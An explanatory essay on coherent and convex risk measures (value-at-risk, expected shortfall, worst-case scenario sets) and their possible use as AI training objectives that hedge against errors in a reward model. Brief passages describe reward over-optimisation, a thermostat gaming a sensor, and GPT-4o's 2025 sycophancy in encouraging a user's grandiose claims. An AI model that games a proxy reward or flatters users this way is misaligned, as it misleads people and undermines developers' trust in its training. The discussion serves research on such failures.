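# Coherent and Convex Risk Measures as a Template for AI Training Objectives under Model Uncertainty

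## What is a risk measure, and what is model uncertainty?

A risk measure is a rule that turns an uncertain loss into one number. Banks and insurers use such rules to decide how much capital to hold against a position. Since the late 1990s, mathematicians have worked out which properties a sensible rule should have. A rule with those properties takes the worst expected loss over a collection of probability models, sometimes with a penalty on the less plausible ones. Machine-learning researchers now use the same mathematics to train AI systems whose model of the world, or of what people want, may be wrong.

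### Losses and two ways to measure the tail

Start with a list of the states the world might turn out to be in. A loss $L$ attaches a number to each state $\omega$, and larger is worse; a gain or a reward is a negative loss. A probability model $P$ attaches a probability to each state. The expected loss is the average of the losses, weighted by those probabilities:

$$E_P[L] = \sum_{\omega} P(\omega)\, L(\omega)$$

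Suppose a bank has made a single loan. Ignoring interest, it loses 100 if the borrower defaults and nothing if the borrower repays. If the probability of default is 4%, the expected loss is 4. That number is useful to a bank with thousands of unrelated loans, but it is a poor guide for a bank with only this one, which will lose either 100 or nothing.

This is why we care about the bad end of the distribution. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, interpret a risk measure as a capital requirement, the amount of money someone must add to a position to make it acceptable to a supervisor. They work with profits, so their signs are the reverse of those here. The amount required depends on what counts as acceptable.

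Value-at-risk (VaR), the most common choice in practice when they wrote, makes a position acceptable if the chance of losing more than the capital is at most some small $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L) = \inf\{m : P[L > m] \le \alpha\}$$

Practitioners usually quote the level as $1 - \alpha$, so $\alpha = 5\%$ gives the "95% VaR". The chance of losing more than $m = 0$ on the loan is 4%, which is under 5%, so the bank needs no capital and the 95% VaR is 0. The VaR would still be 0 if the loan were for a million.

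Expected shortfall (ES) averages VaR over all the levels from zero up to $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(L) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\, du$$

For the loan, $\mathrm{VaR}_u$ is 100 at every level $u$ below 4% and 0 from 4% to 5%, so the 95% ES is $(0.04 \times 100 + 0.01 \times 0)/0.05 = 80$.

Suppose 1,000 such loans are 1,000 runs of the same gamble. We sort the outcomes from worst to best and keep the worst 50, which in a typical sample are 40 defaults and 10 repayments. ES is the average loss among those 50, which is 80, and VaR is the smallest loss among them, which is 0. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, describe VaR as the "minimum loss" in the worst few per cent of cases and ES as the "expected loss" in them.

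People often describe ES as the average of the losses beyond VaR, which leaves out those 10 repayments and gives 100 here. Averaging the losses at least as large as VaR gives 4, because it includes every outcome. When losses vary continuously, these definitions all agree. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, show that the usual definitions give different values when losses come in jumps, as with loans, and that the integral version keeps its good properties there. One of those properties is stability. When $\alpha$ rises from 3.9% to 4.1%, the loan's VaR drops from 100 to 0, while its ES drops from 100 to about 97.6. ES is also called "conditional value-at-risk", or CVaR, a name common in machine learning.

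### Doubt about the model itself

All of this assumes the default rate is 4%. Suppose the bank has a short record of similar borrowers, and default rates of 2%, 4% and 10% all look compatible with it.

| Default probability | Expected loss | 95% VaR | 95% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 0 | 40 |
| 4% | 4 | 0 | 80 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 100 |

Within any one row, the bank does not know whether the borrower will pay, and VaR and ES both summarise this uncertainty about the outcome. The bank also faces model uncertainty, because it does not know which row applies. Neither measure accounts for this when computed from a single row.

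Pooling shows the difference between the two. With 1,000 such loans, defaulting independently at 4%, the bank expects to lose 4,000 and will almost certainly lose less than 6,000. But if the true rate is 10%, it should expect to lose about 10,000, and lending to another thousand borrowers of the same kind would not protect it against the higher default rate.

The economist Frank Knight built a theory of profit on this distinction. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, kept the word "risk" for uncertainty that someone can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind that nobody can. With risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of cases, from calculation or from past statistics, and can get rid of the uncertainty by grouping the cases together. With uncertainty there is usually no group to form, because the situation is too unusual. (The "risk" in "risk measure"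 is looser than Knight's.)

A Bayesian, who represents every belief by a probability, could reject the distinction by putting probabilities on the three rows and averaging them. With equal weights, the default rate is about 5.3%, the bank has a single model again, and the 95% VaR rises from 0 to 100. For one loan, this seems to be a complete answer, and Knight conceded that the distinction makes no difference to conduct in a single isolated case.

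The Bayesian has to average over models, though, and not pick a middling one. Halpern (2018) points out in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* that anyone who treats a coin of unknown bias as a fair coin with independent tosses must be more than 99.9% sure that a million tosses will give between 498,000 and 502,000 heads. Someone who knows nothing about the coin has no good reason to be that sure.

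In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) found that people treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. He describes two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whether the winning color is red or black. No single probability fits both preferences, because red and black would each need a chance below one half in the second urn, and the two chances must add up to one. Some of Ellsberg's respondents kept to their choices after thinking them over, so careless arithmetic is a poor explanation.

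A set of probabilities does fit. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, surveys rules that use such a set. The simplest rule values each bet by its lowest expected payoff over the set. Suppose the chance of black in the unknown urn lies anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. A bet that pays 1 is then worth 0.5 on the known urn and 0.3 on the unknown one, whichever colour wins. The set of models over which someone takes the worst case is called the scenario set.

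If the set contains every model the evidence allows, and the evidence rules out nothing, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1. The rule then ranks a bet on black from the unknown urn below the same bet on an urn with one black ball in a hundred, which seems too cautious. The usual defence is that the set need not contain every model the evidence allows. But then, as Hill notes, the set's width reflects a taste for caution as well as a state of belief, and the rule does not separate the two.

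### What a training objective takes for granted

In reinforcement learning, a developer trains an AI system by trial and error to collect reward. The system follows a policy $\pi$, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the standard objective as

$$\max_\pi \; E\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

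where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $r$ is the reward function, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. The expectation runs over everything that might happen, given the policy and some assumed rule for how the environment responds. Lambert's toy case is a thermostat that switches a heater on and off and earns 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of its target.

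If $L$ is the negative of the total reward, the policy is chosen to minimize expected loss, the same quantity as in the bank's case. It has the same weakness, in two places. The environment may be wrong, for example if the simulated room holds heat better than the real one. The reward may also be wrong. For example, if it depends on a sensor mounted right above the radiator, the thermostat may learn to keep the sensor at a comfortable temperature while the people are too cold. Both kinds of error count as model uncertainty if a "state of the world" includes what people want as well as what happens. Training on one fixed reward function then amounts to using a model $P$ that gives every other reward function probability zero.

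For language models, the reward is the harder part to specify, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns the reward from human judgments. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. People then compare pairs of its answers, and the developers fit a reward model, a second network that learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly. In the basic version, each prompt comes from a fixed dataset and each answer ends the episode, so there is little uncertainty about the environment and nearly all of it is about the reward model.

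Most RLHF in 2026, according to Lambert, adds a penalty for moving far from where training began. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer and $r_\theta$ for the reward model, the objective becomes

$$\max_\pi \; E[r_\theta(x, y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

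$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_{\omega} Q(\omega) \log \frac{Q(\omega)}{P(\omega)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree. For the loan, a model with a 10% default rate has a divergence of about 0.034 from one with 4%. Swapping the two models gives about 0.025, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If $P$ assigns default zero probability, every model that assigns it a positive probability has infinite divergence from $P$.

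The term "reference model" has two meanings here. RLHF practitioners use it for the starting policy. In the theory of risk, it means the probability model $P$ that a firm or a training process begins with, and whose accuracy may later come into doubt. Taken at face value, the RLHF penalty limits how far the system's behaviour can move from the starting policy, without comparing rival accounts of what people want.

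Limiting the movement matters because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and an approximation that works on ordinary answers may fail on the unusual ones that training steers the model towards. Past some point, the reward model's score can keep rising while the true quality of the answers falls, which is called over-optimisation.

Human judgements are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. When they optimised a language model against the proxies, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. When they optimised by sampling many answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest, the gold score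 followed the curve $d(a - bd)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and falls back to its starting value at $d = a/b$.

In their reinforcement-learning runs, the KL penalty improved the gold score no more than early stopping would have, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

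An imperfect reward model does not always produce this curve; it depends on whether the model's errors lie in the direction that optimisation pushes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* itself includes a simple case in which the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and true quality keeps rising with the proxy, only more slowly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an even simpler case, in which the proxy is too high by the same constant everywhere, so it still ranks all answers correctly and does no harm.

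In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic. Lambert reproduces an exchange in which it encouraged a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet. He traces such behaviour to preference data that give too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate.

Developers can slow over-optimisation by collecting fresh human feedback and retraining the reward model, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the gains shrink with each round. They can also stop training early, if they can tell when to stop. With either remedy, the objective is still the expected reward under a single model that is known to be imperfect.

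The theory of risk measures suggests changing the training objective. Suppose two reward models fit the human comparisons equally well. Answer A scores 12 under one and 0 under the other, while answer B scores 6 and 5. Training on the first model alone, or on the average of the two, favours A. Training on the worse of the two scores favours B, which averages slightly less than A but scores at least 5 whichever model is right. Can developers write an objective that hedges in this way against errors in the reward model?

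## How do axioms turn risk into a worst case over probabilities?

In the 1990s, exchanges, securities regulators and banks each had their own rules for how much money to hold against a risky position. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a risk measure should have, as a common standard for judging these rules. They called a measure with all four properties "coherent" and checked three existing methods against them. The first was SPAN, which the Chicago Mercantile Exchange developed to set margins on futures and options. The second was the margin rules of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the National Association of Securities Dealers (SEC/NASD), which set charges for standard combinations of options. The third was quantile-based methods, such as VaR.

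SPAN sets the margin for a simple portfolio of futures and options by calculating its loss in sixteen scenarios. Fourteen of them combine a rise or fall in volatility with one of seven price moves. The other two are extreme price moves, for which SPAN counts only 35% of the loss. The margin is the largest of the sixteen results. Although SPAN doesn't use probabilities explicitly, this margin is also the largest expected loss over sixteen probability models. Fourteen of the models each treat one scenario as certain, and the other two each give an extreme move a 35% chance and otherwise assume nothing changes. Artzner and colleagues showed that every coherent risk measure is likewise the largest expected loss over some set of probability models.

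### Acceptable positions

Suppose a supervisor sorts all possible positions into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and call the acceptable ones the acceptance set $\mathcal{A}$. The risk of a loss $L$ is then the smallest amount of capital that makes it acceptable:

$$\rho(L) = \inf\{m : L - m \in \mathcal{A}\}$$

Adding capital $m$ reduces the loss by $m$ in every state. With capital of 30, the earlier loan loses 70 on default and leaves a surplus of 30 on repayment. A supervisor who accepts only positions that cannot lose money requires capital of 100. At a default rate of 4%, a supervisor who accepts any position with no expected loss requires 4, and one who accepts any position with at most a 5% chance of losing money requires 0, which is the loan's 95% VaR.

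Conversely, a risk measure defines an acceptance set, which contains the positions with $\rho(L) \le 0$. Choosing a measure is therefore equivalent to choosing an acceptance set, and each axiom constrains the set's shape.

### The four axioms

Monotonicity requires that if $L \le L'$ in every state, then $\rho(L) \le \rho(L')$. Engineers and portfolio managers often break this axiom by measuring risk as the expected loss plus a set number of standard deviations. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, points out that this rule can rank a position as riskier than one that does worse in every state. Consider a free lottery ticket that pays 100 with a 1% chance. Its expected loss is −1 and its standard deviation is about 9.95, so with a margin of two standard deviations its "risk" is 18.9. The owner would have to put up capital for a ticket that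 cannot lose money. Hardly anyone objects to monotonicity as a principle, and the complaint is more that it rules out a familiar tool. Ang, Sun and Yao (2018), in *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures*, show that the rule becomes coherent if it counts only deviations above the mean and gives them a weight of at most one.

Cash-additivity is what makes the number an amount of money:

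$$\rho(L + c) = \rho(L) + c$$

Under a coherent risk measure, a position that is certain to lose 10 more needs 10 more in capital. The bank sets the capital aside today but takes the loss later, and the measure counts both in the same units. This is fine when everyone knows the interest rate. *Cash Sub-additive Risk Measures and Interest Rate Ambiguity* (2007) deals with the case where they don't. Covering a certain loss of 104 in a year takes 100 today if the interest rate is 4%, and 104 if it is zero. The paper's weaker axiom requires only that an extra certain loss of $c$ raises the capital by at most $c$. Much of the theory still holds under this axiom, including a representation by penalty functions.

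Positive homogeneity means that risk scales in proportion to size: $\rho(\lambda L) = \lambda \rho(L)$ for every $\lambda > 0$. Without it, a bank that kept its books in cents could get a different answer from one that kept them in euros. But a position ten times as large may be more than ten times as risky, because the owner may not be able to sell it quickly, so convex risk measures are not required to satisfy this axiom.

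Subadditivity is the axiom that caused the most trouble for existing practice:

$$\rho(L + L') \le \rho(L) + \rho(L')$$

Holding two positions together should require no more capital than holding them apart. Otherwise, a trader could reduce the margin by opening two accounts, and a firm could reduce its capital requirement by splitting into two companies. The axiom also lets a bank manage risk by giving each trading desk its own limit, because if every desk stays within its limit, the bank as a whole stays within the sum of the limits.

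A critic can reply that mergers sometimes create danger. If total capital stays the same, a merger can never increase the total shortfall, but it can change who bears the loss. Suppose two companies hold 50 of capital each, and one loses 200. If they are separate, the first company's creditors lose 150 and the second's lose nothing. If they have merged, the creditors as a group lose only 100, but the second company's creditors share that loss. The objection is stronger when subadditivity lets the merged firm hold less capital than the two companies did separately, because the total shortfall can then grow.

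### Two loans

VaR satisfies the other three axioms but fails subadditivity. For example, consider two loans that each have a 4% chance of losing 100, with independent defaults. The 95% VaR of each loan alone is 0, because the chance of a loss is less than 5%. For the pair, the chance of at least one default is 7.84% and the chance of two is 0.16%, so the 95% VaR is 100.

For ES, take the worst 5% of cases. Both loans default in 0.16% of cases, and a single default fills the remaining 4.84%:

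$$\mathrm{ES} = \frac{0.0016 \times 200 + 0.0484 \times 100}{0.05} = 103.2$$

| Measure at the 95% level | Each loan alone | Sum of the two | Both held together |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| ES | 80 | 160 | 103.2 |
| Average of losses at least as large as VaR | 4 | 8 | 102.0 |

A bank that wanted a low VaR would lend 200 to one borrower, for a VaR of 0, rather than 100 to each of two. A bank that wanted a low ES would split the money, since the single large loan has an ES of 160. The smaller reserve is also safer here. Two separate lenders, each with one loan of 100 and capital of 80, can expect to lose a combined 1.6 beyond their capital on average. A single lender with both loans and capital of 103.2 runs short only if both borrowers default, and its expected loss beyond capital is about 0.15.

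A VaR of 100 is reasonable for the pair, and the mistake is in the VaR of 0 for each loan on its own. With 1,000 such loans, the pooled VaR is about 5,000, which is also reasonable, but the separate VaRs still sum to 0.

The table's last row shows that the average of the losses at least as large as VaR also fails subadditivity, at 102 for the pair against a total of 8 for the two loans measured separately. Artzner and colleagues knew about this problem and proposed the worst conditional expectation, which is the largest average loss over any event whose probability exceeds 5%. Acerbi and Tasche found that its value depends on how finely the states of the world are described, as well as on the distribution of the loss. If the only states are "default" and "repay", the only events with more than a 5% chance are repayment and the whole space, so a single loan's worst conditional expectation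 is 4. Adding a second, unrelated borrower to the states creates the event "at least one default", which has a probability of 7.84%. The first loan's average loss within that event is about 51, so its worst conditional expectation rises from 4 to about 51 even though the loan hasn't changed. ES avoids this problem because it can count a fraction of a state. It fills the loan's worst 5% by adding 1 percentage point of the repayment probability to the probability of default.

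VaR's failure to be subadditive in general doesn't matter if losses follow a normal distribution, because VaR is then the mean plus a fixed number of standard deviations, which is subadditive at the usual confidence levels. It does matter for lumpy or lopsided losses, such as those on loans and options. Acerbi and Tasche nevertheless treat coherence as part of what "risk measure" means, and argue that an incoherent measure of risk makes as little sense as an incoherent measure of temperature. That definition seems too strong to me, because it would also rule out measures that give up positive homogeneity for good reasons.

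### From axioms to a worst case

Suppose the world has $n$ possible states. A loss is then a list of $n$ numbers, and a probability model is a list of $n$ non-negative weights that add up to one. The dual representation theorem is that $\rho$ satisfies the four axioms exactly when there is a closed, convex set $\mathcal{Q}$ of probability models such that

$$\rho(L) = \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} E_Q[L]$$

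"Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" means that it contains its boundary. Neither requirement is very restrictive, because adding mixtures or boundary points to a set of models never changes the worst expected loss.

One direction is easy to prove. Let $\rho$ be the largest expected loss over any such set. A larger loss in every state has a larger expectation under every model, adding $c$ to the loss adds $c$ to every expectation, and scaling the loss by a positive factor scales every expectation by that factor. The maximum therefore has the same properties. It is also subadditive, because $\rho(L + L')$ uses a single worst model for both losses, while $\rho(L) + \rho(L')$ allows a different one for each. Hence $\rho(L + L') \le \rho(L) + \rho(L')$.

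The other direction starts with the acceptance set, $\mathcal{A} = \{L : \rho(L) \le 0\}$. By positive homogeneity and subadditivity, scaling an acceptable loss or adding two of them gives another acceptable loss, so $\mathcal{A}$ is a convex cone with its tip at zero. Homogeneity also gives $\rho(0) = 0$, so by monotonicity $\mathcal{A}$ contains every position that cannot lose money. If two losses differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, monotonicity and cash-additivity keep their risks within $\varepsilon$ of each other, so $\rho$ is continuous and $\mathcal{A}$ is closed.

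Now take any loss $L$ and an amount of capital $m$ that is too small, so that $m < \rho(L)$. By cash-additivity, $\rho(L - m) = \rho(L) - m > 0$, and $L - m$ lies outside $\mathcal{A}$. The separating hyperplane theorem guarantees a flat surface between a closed convex set and any point outside it. In numbers, there are weights $z(\omega)$ and a constant $b$ such that

$$\sum_\omega z(\omega) K(\omega) \;\le\; b \;<\; \sum_\omega z(\omega)\,\big(L(\omega) - m\big) \quad \text{for every } K \in \mathcal{A}$$

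Since zero is in $\mathcal{A}$, $b$ is at least zero. The left-hand sum is never positive, because if it were positive for some $K$, scaling up $K$ would eventually make the sum exceed $b$, and every scaled copy is still in the cone. So the weighted sum is at most zero for every acceptable position and strictly positive for $L - m$.

The weights can be rescaled into probabilities. A position that gains 1 in state $\omega$ and nothing elsewhere is acceptable, so $-z(\omega) \le 0$, and no weight is negative. The weights cannot all be zero, because the sum for $L - m$ is positive. Dividing them by their total gives a probability model $Q$, with $E_Q[K] \le 0$ for every acceptable $K$ and $E_Q[L] > m$.

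Let $\mathcal{Q}$ be the set of all probability models under which no acceptable position has a positive expected loss. Since $L - \rho(L)$ is acceptable, the expected loss of $L$ is at most $\rho(L)$ under every model in $\mathcal{Q}$. The $Q$ just found belongs to $\mathcal{Q}$, and $m$ could be any number below $\rho(L)$, so the expected loss of $L$ comes as close to $\rho(L)$ as we like under some models in $\mathcal{Q}$. Because $\mathcal{Q}$ is closed and bounded, the expected loss equals $\rho(L)$ under at least one of them, which completes the proof.

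Ang and colleagues trace the two properties of probability weights to separate axioms. Monotonicity makes the weights nonnegative, and the rule that a certain loss of $c$ has risk $c$ makes them add up to one. The expected loss plus two standard deviations is also a worst case over sets of weights, but some of those weights are negative, so it can assign positive risk to a free lottery ticket. They also note that the closed convex set is unique, so anyone who adopts a coherent measure also adopts a particular scenario set, even if they never write it down.

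The axioms do not help with choosing the set. If it contains only the reference model, $\rho$ is the expected loss, which Rockafellar calls coherent but perhaps too feeble. If it contains every probability model, $\rho$ is the largest possible loss, which is coherent and very conservative. A planner who considers only one state, chosen as the best guess of the future, also has a coherent measure. A bank that considers only the state in which its borrower repays would therefore satisfy all four axioms, yet its capital requirement would be zero, as it was with VaR. Coherence rules out certain inconsistencies between positions, but a coherent measure can still omit important dangers.

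A developer who trains on the worse of two reward models' scores also uses a coherent measure. Its scenario set contains the two models and all their mixtures. Whether the measure protects against a wrong reward depends on what the two models fail to capture.

### The scenario set of expected shortfall

For ES, the scenario set has a simple description. It contains every model that raises no state's probability by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$:

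$$\mathcal{Q}_\alpha = \left\{Q : Q(\omega) \le \frac{P(\omega)}{\alpha} \text{ for every } \omega\right\}$$

At the 95% level, the factor is 20. To find the worst model in the set, we put as much probability as the cap allows on the state with the largest loss, then on the next largest, and so on until the total reaches one. This multiplies the probabilities of the worst 5% of cases under $P$ by 20 and sets the rest to zero, so the expected loss is the average loss over that 5%.

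Under the cap, the loan's probability of default can rise from 4% to 80%. Repayment gets the remaining 20%, so the expected loss is $0.8 \times 100 = 80$, as before. With a default rate of 2%, the cap is 40% and ES is 40. At 10%, the cap would be 200%, so it no longer binds and the worst model makes default certain.

The same set explains why two loans need 103.2 rather than 160. Each loan alone is at its worst when its default probability is 80%. If both loans had that probability under one model, both borrowers would default together at least 60% of the time. But the reference model gives a joint default a probability of only 0.16%, and the set allows at most twenty times that, or 3.2%. Under the worst model for the pair, both default with probability 3.2% and exactly one defaults with probability 96.8%, which gives $0.032 \times 200 + 0.968 \times 100 = 103.2$. Diversification helps because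 the set limits the probability of a joint default, so the benefit depends on the reference model being roughly right that the defaults are independent.

This set is derived from $P$ and $\alpha$, not from the bank's view of which models are plausible. Nobody who estimates a default rate of 4% seriously suspects 80%. The worst case over the set is another way to write an average over the tail of $P$. A bank that doubts the 4% has to add other candidate rates separately. The largest of several coherent measures is itself coherent, and Ang and colleagues show that its scenario set contains every member of the separate sets and their mixtures. This combined measure covers doubt about both the outcome and the model. With candidate default rates of 2%, 4% and 10%, the separate ES figures are 40, 80 and 100, so the combined measure is 100.

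### Making it computable

A bank usually wants a portfolio with a low ES, but ES is awkward to minimize from its definition. The definition involves VaR, and every change in the portfolio can change which cases belong to the tail. Researchers had already found that VaR can have many local minima as a function of the positions, so an algorithm may settle on a portfolio far from the best one.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that avoids the problem:

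$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(L) = \min_{t} \left\{ t + \frac{1}{\alpha} E_P\big[\max(L - t,\, 0)\big] \right\}$$

We can think of $t$ as a reserve. The bank pays for the reserve, plus $1/\alpha$ times the expected amount by which losses exceed it. For the loan at the 95% level, a reserve of 100 costs 100, a reserve of 50 costs $50 + 20 \times 0.04 \times 50 = 90$, and no reserve costs $20 \times 0.04 \times 100 = 80$. A negative reserve costs more than no reserve. The minimum cost, 80, is the ES, and the reserve that gives it, 0, is the VaR.

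The formula follows from the scenario set in a few steps, as Ang and colleagues show. For any model $Q$ in the set and any $t$,

$$E_Q[L] = t + E_Q[L - t] \le t + E_Q[\max(L - t, 0)] \le t + \frac{1}{\alpha} E_P[\max(L - t, 0)]$$

The last step uses the cap on $Q$. Both inequalities become equalities when $t$ is the VaR and $Q$ puts as much probability as the cap allows on losses above $t$, and any remainder on losses equal to $t$.

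The practical gain is that an algorithm can choose the portfolio and $t$ at the same time, without working out VaR first. If the loss is a convex function of the positions, the whole expression is convex, and any local minimum is a global one. The expectation can also give way to an average over $q$ sampled scenarios. If the loss is linear in the positions, the problem then becomes a linear programme, a type that standard software solves at very large sizes. Each scenario $k$ gets an extra variable $u_k$ for the overshoot, and the programme minimises

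$$t + \frac{1}{q\alpha}\sum_{k=1}^{q} u_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_k \ge 0, \;\; u_k \ge L_k - t$$

Rockafellar and Uryasev tested the method on a problem with a known answer. With normally distributed returns and a binding target for the average return, the portfolio with the lowest ES also has the lowest variance. In their example, that portfolio was 45.2% large US stocks, 11.6% government bonds and 43.2% small-company stocks. Using 10,000 evenly spread sample points at the 95% level, their method gave 45.7%, 11.4% and 42.9% in about 12 seconds on a 300 MHz computer. The results converged more slowly with ordinary random samples.

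They also hedged a portfolio of Japanese shares and options whose losses were far from normally distributed. One of the hedges had a negative VaR, meaning a 95% chance of making at least a certain gain. In the other 5% of cases, it lost almost six times that gain on average. Adjusting four options at once brought ES down to about a tenth of its level under the best single adjustment.

The first paper assumed that losses vary continuously, which excludes loans and, strictly speaking, any finite list of scenarios. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the approach to losses that come in jumps. Acerbi and Tasche showed that the quantity in the formula always equals their ES.

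### Beyond finite lists of states

Delbaen, one of the four authors of the original axioms, carried the definition over to general probability spaces. With infinitely many states the proof needs some extra continuity, which Ang and colleagues add as a fifth axiom. (Decisions over several periods need a further condition, to keep today's ranking in line with tomorrow's.)

Kusuoka proved in 2001 that ES is the building block for a large family of coherent measures. These are the law-invariant ones, which depend only on the distribution of the loss under the reference model. If the probability space has no indivisible lumps, every such measure has the form

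$$\rho(L) = \sup_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} \int_{(0,1]} \mathrm{ES}_\alpha(L)\, \mu(d\alpha)$$

where each $\mu$ is a way of weighting the levels $\alpha$. In words, we average ES over different tail sizes, and take the worst result over a set of such averages. Kusuoka (2007), in *A remark on law invariant convex risk measures*, later gave a simpler proof of the version for convex measures.

The condition about lumps is needed because the representation can fail on finite spaces, as *Kusuoka representations of coherent risk measures in general probability spaces* (2015) notes. The single loan is an example. It has only two states, with probabilities 4% and 96%, so no two different losses have the same distribution, and every risk measure is therefore law-invariant. That includes the measure that counts only the loss in the repayment state, which gives the loan a risk of 0. But ES at any level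 is at least the expected loss, which is 4, so no average of ES values can equal 0.

Law invariance is also a drawback under model uncertainty. Suppose the reference model gives black a probability of one half in both of Ellsberg's urns, one with a known mix of colors and the other with an unknown mix. A bet on black then has the same distribution for either urn, so a law-invariant measure must assign both bets the same risk. A measure can distinguish them only if its scenario set allows a wider range of probabilities for the unknown urn.

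### Older routes to the same theorem

Several fields developed this mathematics before finance did. Ang and colleagues credit the finite version of the theorem to the statistician Peter Huber, whose 1981 book on robust statistics studied "upper expectations". An upper expectation is the largest expected value over a set of distributions.

Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability starts from betting. Pelessoni and Vicig's *Convex Imprecise Previsions* describes its central object, the lower prevision, as the highest price at which someone is willing to buy a gamble. Suppose a ball is either red or black, and a person would pay up to 0.6 for a bet that pays 1 if it is red and up to 0.6 for a bet that pays 1 if it is black. Anyone could sell this person both bets for 1.2 and pay back 1, so the buyer would be certain to lose 0.2. Prices of 0.3 for each bet avoid this. Walley's coherence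 condition is somewhat stronger than avoiding a sure loss, and prices satisfy it exactly when there is one set of probabilities over which each price is the lowest expected payoff of its bet. This is the same theorem as the one for coherent risk measures, with payoffs in place of losses and a minimum in place of a maximum, although Walley's argument doesn't involve a supervisor or capital.

In economics, Gilboa and Schmeidler derived a worst case from preferences in 1989. They considered a person choosing between acts, each of which gives a lottery over outcomes in every state. They assumed standard conditions, such as transitivity and continuity, and two less familiar ones. The first is uncertainty aversion, which means that if the person is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. For example, someone may be indifferent between betting on red and betting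 on black in Ellsberg's unknown urn. Tossing a fair coin to pick the colour gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains, and an uncertainty-averse person likes this at least as much as either bet. The second condition is certainty-independence, which means that mixing both acts with the same constant outcome never reverses the preference between them. The usual theory requires this for mixing with any act, which rules out Ellsberg's choices.

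These conditions hold exactly when the person ranks acts by

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{C}} E_P[u(f)]$$

where $f$ is the act, $u$ is a utility function and $\mathcal{C}$ is a closed, convex set of probabilities. The proof runs through a separating hyperplane, as above, and the steps match. Certainty-independence plays the part of cash-additivity, and uncertainty aversion that of subadditivity. Where the theories part is in the origin of the set. Gilboa and Schmeidler recover a unique $\mathcal{C}$ from the choices a person already makes, as long as the person is not indifferent between everything. A supervisor or a developer has no such choices to consult and has to decide which models go in.

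## What if doubtful models are penalised instead of excluded?

A scenario set either counts a model in full or excludes it, while a penalty lets a doubtful model count in part. Take the earlier pair of reward models, which score answer A at 12 and 0, and answer B at 6 and 5. Suppose the developer trusts the second model less, and so adds a few points to each of its scores before taking the worse of the two models' scores for each answer. If the developer adds 3 points, the worst score is 3 for A and 6 for B, so training still favours B. If the developer adds 8, the worst score is 8 for A and 6 for B, so training favours A. In terms of losses, the added points are a penalty that the developer subtracts from the less plausible model's expected loss. Risk measures that work this way are called convex, and they replace two of the four axioms, subadditivity and positive homogeneity, with the weaker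 axiom of convexity.

### Why risk need not scale with size

Under a coherent measure, any multiple of an acceptable position is also acceptable. Suppose a bank lends 100 at 15% interest and measures risk as the worst expected loss over default rates of 2%, 4% and 10%. Even at 10%, the bank expects to gain 3.5, so the loan needs no capital. By the same rule, a loan of 100 million to the same borrower needs none either. Föllmer and Weber call this feature of coherence questionable from a financial point of view.

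*Convex measures of risk and trading constraints* (Föllmer and Schied, 2002) gives liquidity as an example. Someone with a few shares can sell them at the market price, but selling a large block may push the price down, so a position twice as large can be more than twice as hard to sell.

Limits on hedging have a similar effect. Suppose the bank uses the 95% ES, ignores interest, and can insure at most 100 of lending against default, for a premium of 6. The measured risk of a loan of 100 is then 6 instead of 80. A loan of 200 leaves 100 uninsured, so its measured risk is 86, more than twice as much. Accounting for the limited hedge therefore turns a coherent measure into one that is no longer coherent.

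Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin (2002), in *Putting order in risk measures*, extended the theory independently, and so did David Heath, one of the four authors of the original axioms. The extended theory keeps monotonicity and cash-additivity, and replaces the other two axioms with convexity:

$$\rho(\lambda L + (1-\lambda)L') \le \lambda\rho(L) + (1-\lambda)\rho(L') \quad \text{for } 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

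A bank that divides its money between two positions then faces at most the weighted average of their risks. Föllmer and Knispel point out in *Convex Risk Measures* that this bound follows from a weaker-looking condition, that a mixture is never riskier than the riskier of its parts. If each position is given exactly the capital it needs, both have zero risk, so their mixture has a risk of at most zero. Taking the capital out gives the weighted-average bound.

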